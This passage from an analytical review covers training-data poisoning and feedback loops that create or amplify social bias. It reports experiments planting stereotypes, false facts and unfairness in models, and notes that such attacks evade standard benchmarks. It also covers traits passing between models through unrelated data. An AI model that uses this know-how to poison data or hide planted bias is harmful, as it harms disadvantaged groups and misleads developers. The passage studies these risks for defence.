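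A few planted documents barely change how often a corpus links a social group with a job if it already contains a great deal of ordinary text about both. Suppose a corpus mentions an engineer's gender a million times, and 25% of those mentions are of women. If somebody plants 250 documents that each mention ten male engineers, women's share falls to 24.94% (250,000 / 1,002,500). In a corpus 20 times as large, the same documents would lower it only to 24.997%.

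This suggests that the effect of contamination mainly depends on the contaminated share of the records relevant to a particular behaviour. For a unique trigger, that share is 100% however large the corpus is, so an attacker only needs to plant enough documents for the model to learn from. The share falls as the corpus grows if the target is a common stereotype. The same reasoning would explain why a few articles could move rare words such as "hers", and it is consistent with small groups being more exposed.

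Even this rule is too simple, because clean records can sometimes strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), adding 100,000 clean records to 5,000 contaminated ones raised the unwanted trait from 0% to 72% of responses to prompts containing the trigger.

### Experiments with competing evidence

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) directly tested how true and false answers in training text compete, using facts instead of stereotypes. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how often the text gave a false answer.

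| False statements as a share of the text | Share of the models' answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | above 55% |

Raising the share of false statements also raised their number, so the table alone does not separate the two effects, but a rough comparison is possible. When every statement was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. When 10% were false, the models were trained on a similar number of false statements over the full 12,000 steps, yet few of their answers changed. The true statements probably counteracted the false ones.

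Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, came closer to the question about stereotypes. They fine-tuned models on a general set of instructions plus a few records that paired African American English with racist stereotypes. They then used an automated classifier to score the toxicity of the models' replies to that dialect. Two of their conditions used the same number of contaminated records with different amounts of clean data:

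| Model | No contaminated records | 200 among about 4,000 clean (5%) | 200 among 15,000 clean (1.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6 | 23.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 35.1 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 24.1 |

For three of the four models, the score in the last column is higher than the score in the column before it. The two scores would be about the same if only the number of contaminated records mattered, and the last would be lower if only their share mattered. The results are also erratic. In the larger dataset, Llama 3B scored 16.6 with 50 contaminated records and 1.5 with 100. One score per condition is too few to tell how much of this is chance.

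Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the results from the two Llama models support this only in some conditions. With 200 records in the larger dataset, the 1B model was far more toxic than the larger model. The experiment shows that 200 records can teach some models a racial stereotype during fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the clean instructions probably contained few ordinary replies to African American English, so the dialect worked much like a rare trigger.

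For a general loss of quality, researchers usually describe the damage in terms of the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text of OLMo-style models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ

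Both C and a varied with model size and training length. Each clean document adds competing evidence about language in general, so it makes sense that dilution helps here.

### Widening fairness gaps on purpose

Security researchers have also corrupted training data specifically to make classifiers unfair. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) did this with the COMPAS data on reoffending. Adding more contaminated records widened the gap between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. When the researchers had no access to the target model, the results became unstable once contaminated records exceeded about 20%. Contamination designed only to reduce accuracy affected fairness much less.

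In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) widened gender gaps in the COMPAS data and in datasets on credit and drug use. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) compared two of the methods from the 2020 paper with a new one. The table shows some of the COMPAS results as percentage-point changes from a model trained on clean data. The gap in error rates is the larger of the gaps in false positives and false negatives.

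| Classifier and method | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, earlier method selected for accuracy | −0.3 | +15.5 | +33.6 |
| Logistic regression, earlier method selected for unfairness | −13.4 | +60.8 | +66.5 |
| Logistic regression, new method | −28.1 | +76.8 | +77.0 |
| Decision tree, earlier method selected for accuracy | −1.3 | −7.2 | −5.0 |
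| Decision tree, new method | −30.6 | +77.5 | +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, new method | −4.4 | +11.4 | +15.9 |

The first row is the most worrying, because the gaps widened much more than accuracy changed. The new method caused larger gaps, but it also lowered accuracy by 28 points, which a developer would probably notice. The effect also depended on the type of classifier. The earlier method narrowed the decision tree's gaps, and even the new one had a limited effect on the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each person by the most similar records.

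Chan and Tong say their attack requires a small fraction of contaminated data, but these figures come from adding as many contaminated records as clean ones, so ε = 0.5. The COMPAS data also had only eight features. The experiments show that an attack can make a model much less fair with little loss of accuracy, but they are poor evidence that a slight distortion has a large effect in a high-dimensional model.

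### Why overall accuracy can miss the harm

Suppose a group makes up 2% of the people in a test set, and contamination lowers the model's accuracy for that group from 90% to 60%. If nothing changes for anyone else, the fall in overall accuracy is

0.02 × 30 points = 0.6 points

With 1,000 people in the test set and an accuracy of about 90%, chance alone typically shifts measured accuracy by about 0.9 points, so a developer would have no reason to suspect a problem. Testing the group's 20 members separately would probably reveal it, because their accuracy falls by 30 points, while chance would typically shift the measurement by only about 11.

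A gap between groups can widen with no loss of accuracy if wrongful rejections in one group replace wrongful acceptances. There is also a mathematical reason to expect bias to change before accuracy does. Halder and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, a small contaminated share ε moves a model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε but raises its average error only in proportion to ε². The average error is already at its minimum, so small parameter changes barely affect it. A bias score is usually not at a minimum, so it should change roughly in proportion to ε. Cutting contamination to a tenth would then reduce the extra error to a hundredth but the change in bias only to a tenth. The scaling for bias is an inference from their theorem, and the power law they measured in language models did not have the exponent of 2 that the theorem predicts for error.

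General benchmarks for language models have the same weakness. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 contaminated records to 1,000 clean ones to make models insert particular names, places, animals or years during one kind of task. In the worst configuration for each model, 11 of 12 models did this more than 70% of the time, but scores on three standard benchmarks moved by only about 1 point on average. These insertions did not disadvantage any group, but the same benchmarks could also miss a planted stereotype.

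The amount of harm a developer measures also depends on the test inputs. In Abbas and colleagues' most extreme result, the contaminated Llama 1B model had a toxicity score of 66.1 on prompts in African American English and 7.4 on prompts in standard American English. A developer who tested the model only in standard American English would have missed most of the harm.

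## What happens when biased outputs become training data

A biased model can pass its bias on to later models if its outputs enter their training data or if it influences the people who supply that data. Suppose a lender trains a model on its loan officers' decisions and then shows the officers the model's recommendations. If the recommendations sway them, their new decisions carry some of the model's bias into the training data for the next model.

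### When a bias grows, stays level or fades

Suppose the officers slightly favour group A. When they have to choose between two equally good applicants, they pick the one from A 52% of the time. The log-odds of this preference, L, is the natural logarithm of the odds. Here L = ln(52/48) = 0.08, while an even split would give 0. In a simple version of the loop, each round multiplies the log-odds by a constant k:

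L in the next round = k × L in this round

If a model chooses A over B 52% of the time, the effect of training on its own outputs depends on k, the factor by which each round multiplies the log-odds of A. If k is 1, A's share stays at 52%. If k is 0.5, it falls to 51% after one round and 50.5% after two. If k is 2, as when sampling at a temperature of 0.5, for example, it rises to 54% after one round and 93% after five.

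Fresh data can slow or stop the growth. The table shows A's share of the model's choices when k is 2 and the lender mixes new, perfectly balanced decisions into every training set after the first.

| Fresh share of each later training set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% | 65% | 78% | 93% |
| 25% | 54% | 56% | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
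| 75% | 54% | 52% | 51% | 50.5% | 50.2% |

If a share r of the training data is fresh and balanced, it multiplies a small bias by about 1 − r, and the model then multiplies the result by k. The bias therefore grows if k(1 − r) is above 1, stays level if it equals 1 and fades if it is below 1. Stopping the growth takes about 9% fresh data when k = 1.1 and 50% when k = 2.

Fresh data that shares the original bias helps much less. If half of each training set is new decisions with the same 52/48 split, A's share eventually climbs to about 76% instead of staying at 54%. Whenever k is above 1, the model ends up more biased than the fresh data, however much the lender adds.

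When k = 1, a model's outputs look like random draws from its training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that how much a feedback loop amplifies bias is closely linked to whether the model behaves this way. A model that always chooses the most likely answer does not, because it turns a 52/48 split in its training data into 100/0 in its outputs.

### How a biased model changes its users

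*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best evidence on the human part of the loop, from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw each array of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

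The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. On 300 new arrays, again half sad and half happy, it answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time.

To find out why the bias grew, they trained the same network on other sets of labels. The bias columns show how far the share of "more sad" answers exceeded 50%.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
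|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels with a slight excess of "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

With the same 3-point bias in the labels, results ranged from no amplification to a network that answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network could learn to read the faces, and it copied the bias without amplifying it. When the labels were otherwise random, the network could learn nothing useful from the faces, so it always gave the more common answer. A small systematic error is therefore more dangerous in data that also contain many random errors, even though those errors favour neither answer.

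Another 50 people then used the network trained on the participants' judgements. They first judged arrays alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Their initial answers became more biased, averaging 56.3% "more sad" across the 300 arrays and reaching 61.44% in the last of six blocks. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same array, so they were not simply copying it.

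People did not amplify the bias in this way among themselves. A separate group that learned from the original participants' judgements chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the original 53.08%. A further 50 people who saw that group's answers showed no significant change. The network had more influence partly because it was more biased, but how the researchers presented it also mattered. Participants switched their answer in 32.72% of disagreements with the network, compared with 16.84% when they were told the same network was a human.

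These figures give a rough value for k. The log-odds rose from 0.12 in the original labels to 0.63 in the network, then fell to 0.25 in the people who used it. One pass through the loop therefore roughly doubled the log-odds, as in the table above. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new judgements, so nobody knows whether another round would have doubled them again. The bias they studied concerned facial expressions and did not disadvantage any group.

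Researchers tested whether pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion affect a social judgement. When they asked it for financial managers, 85% of the people it drew were white men. One hundred participants chose which of six people, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.36% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.20% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share barely changed (28.42% to 27.28%). Brief exposure can therefore shift a stereotype, but the researchers measured the shift straight away and do not know how long it lasts.

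An accurate model can also improve its users' judgments. In a moving-dots task with 120 participants, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each answer before seeing the algorithm's estimate. A biased algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People noticed the accurate algorithm's influence more than the biased one's, although the two effects were equally strong by the researchers' measure. Users who don't notice a model's influence are unlikely to correct for it when they produce new labels.

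### Chains of models

Some feedback loops need no human participants. In one set of experiments in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained a series of image classifiers, each on labels assigned by the previous one. On two datasets of digits, which they had coloured to create artificial groups, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations. On the harder dataset, the gaps between groups in favourable predictions and in error rates both widened by about 20 percentage points.

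The same happened with FairFace, a collection of face photographs that is well balanced by race and gender. The classifiers had to recognise gender, and the researchers compared their performance across races and ages. Accuracy fell from 57% to chance within 10 generations, while the gap in error rates widened by about 20 points. The gap grew even though the original data were balanced, but these classifiers performed poorly from the start.

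A developer could easily miss this decline because it was visible only when the classifiers were tested against the original data. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it seemed almost 100% accurate and had almost no gap in error rates.

In other chains, each image generator learned from its predecessor's pictures. With the CelebA photographs, where the groups were men and women, the minority group's share of the generated pictures eventually fell to 0%. But the majority did not always gain. In one collection of coloured digits, the pictures came to resemble an 8, a digit in the favoured class, while the balance between the colour groups hardly changed. The FairFace pictures deteriorated badly but stayed balanced. It was hard to predict from the original data which group or class would take over.

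Using real data for half of the training set greatly slowed the decline. The researchers also tried selecting training examples to represent groups and classes as equally as possible. This reduced unfairness in several of the chains, but not in the FairFace classifiers, because the generator that supplied their images produced too few images of people of some races to select from.

Real data may also become biased. If a model serves some people badly and they stop using it, they disappear from later data. When the researchers simulated this, the real half of the training data became skewed too. They also studied a worst case, in which all the synthetic data came from the previous model. Text and images on the web come from many models and people, so a real feedback loop would probably be slower and less regular.

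### Bias amplification and model collapse

The disappearance of CelebA's minority group is an example of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on generated data. The usual explanation is sampling error. If one record in 1,000 describes a rare kind of person, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on that sample may never generate such a record, leaving the next model with no examples to learn from.

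Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification* that bias amplification is a separate process from model collapse. Collapse comes from losing information by chance, while amplification comes from a consistent pull in one direction. The recurrence above supports this distinction in principle, because its bias grows without any sampling error. The version of the paper published in December 2025 makes the same point with statistical simulations.

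The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these articles, had it write 1,518 new ones, fine-tuned the next version on those, and continued for ten generations. A separate classifier judged the political leaning of each generated article.

| Stage | Right-leaning articles |
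|---|---|
| Real articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0, trained on the real articles | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, keeping 10% of the real articles in each round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, keeping all earlier training data | 42.7% |

The balanced articles did not remove the model's existing lean, and repeated training increased it. Keeping real articles in the training data prevented most of the quality loss and brought the right-leaning share below its starting point, though that share remained above one third. Under the recurrence, even 10% balanced data can be enough if each round adds only a little bias.

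Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,518 articles, all from centre outlets, to separate the two processes. Keeping 10% of the real articles again prevented collapse, but the share of centre articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. They explain that real data can't correct a bias the data also contain. The same limit applies in the recurrence with fresh decisions split 52/48.

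This result is weaker than it looks because all of the real articles came from centre outlets. The outputs became more one-sided from one generation to the next as they approached the composition of the original data, but at 88.2% they had still not reached it. The experiment shows that a lean can grow between generations even when collapse is prevented, but it doesn't show amplification beyond the original data.

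Evidence from inside the model also suggests that bias and text quality change through separate processes. Across 66 fine-tuned versions, the researchers looked for neurons (the network's individual computing units) whose weights changed along with bias or with text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked bias and 1,033 tracked quality, with 389 in both sets. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap is close to what one would expect from separate processes. But this evidence is also limited because it is correlational, and nobody altered these neurons to test whether they cause either effect.

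Two features of the main experiment make the size of the amplification hard to interpret. The model always chose the most likely next word, which can exaggerate a bias even without a feedback loop. The classifier was also trained on articles written by people, so its labels may be unreliable for the generated articles, which became increasingly repetitive and were largely incoherent by generation 10.

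Perplexity improved as the articles got worse, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that when language models were repeatedly trained on synthetic versions of the online biographies in Bias in Bios, gaps between demographic groups widened well before the usual signs of collapse, even while perplexity improved. The effect was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own output. A developer who waits for text quality to fall before adding real data may therefore act too late to prevent the bias.

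### Traits that pass through unrelated output

Research on subliminal learning suggests that removing biased passages from generated text before training on it may not be enough to break the loop. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one language model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those sequences. Although the sequences contained no references to cats, the student sometimes acquired the obsession.

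Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it has also appeared in smaller open models. Researchers dispute how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect would matter less for pretraining, where developers train all the weights. Cho, Kim and colleagues (*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, 2026) found that social prejudice can pass between models in a similar way.

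### Bias from chance results

A model can also develop a bias while it is in use, without contaminated training data about the groups concerned. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game that psychologists had previously used with people. Language models had to fill jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose between four applicants, each from a different invented group (Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki), and was then told whether the person it hired had succeeded.

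Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. But if the first Tufa doctor did well, a model would tend to keep hiring Tufa doctors, without trying enough doctors from the other groups to show that they were just as good.

The jobs fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured segregation by how unevenly each group was spread across these types:

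stratification = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job distributions

Entropy, measured here in bits, is 2 when a group's members are spread evenly over the four job types and 0 when they all do the same type. The score therefore runs from 0 for no segregation to 2 for complete segregation.

| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
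| Leading language models, average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely spread out evenly. The researchers ran the game 30 times for each model and type of prompt. The jobs each group ended up in varied widely between runs, about as much as they did among human participants. If the models had linked the invented names with particular jobs during training, the same groups would have tended to get the same jobs across runs. The preferences therefore came mostly from chance results within each game.

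Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than older and smaller ones from the same families, although newer models usually do better on standard bias tests such as BBQ. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made a significant difference in only one of the four models tested. Telling the models to value diversity as well as successful hires reduced this segregation most reliably.

The high success rate partly explains the result. Because every applicant was equally likely to succeed, a model did no worse by repeating its first choice than by trying others. When the researchers lowered the chance of success to 10%, most models explored more and segregated less, though by varying amounts. Real employers also have more information about applicants than a group name. Training may have produced the tendency to repeat an early success, but a model could develop a preference for a particular group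 without having learned that preference in training.

Bias can therefore grow without contaminated training data, and bias that starts this way can contaminate later data. If an employer trained its next model on the records of such a game, the data might include ten successful Tufa doctors and no Weki doctors. Every record would be accurate, but the next model would have no evidence that a Weki could do the job.
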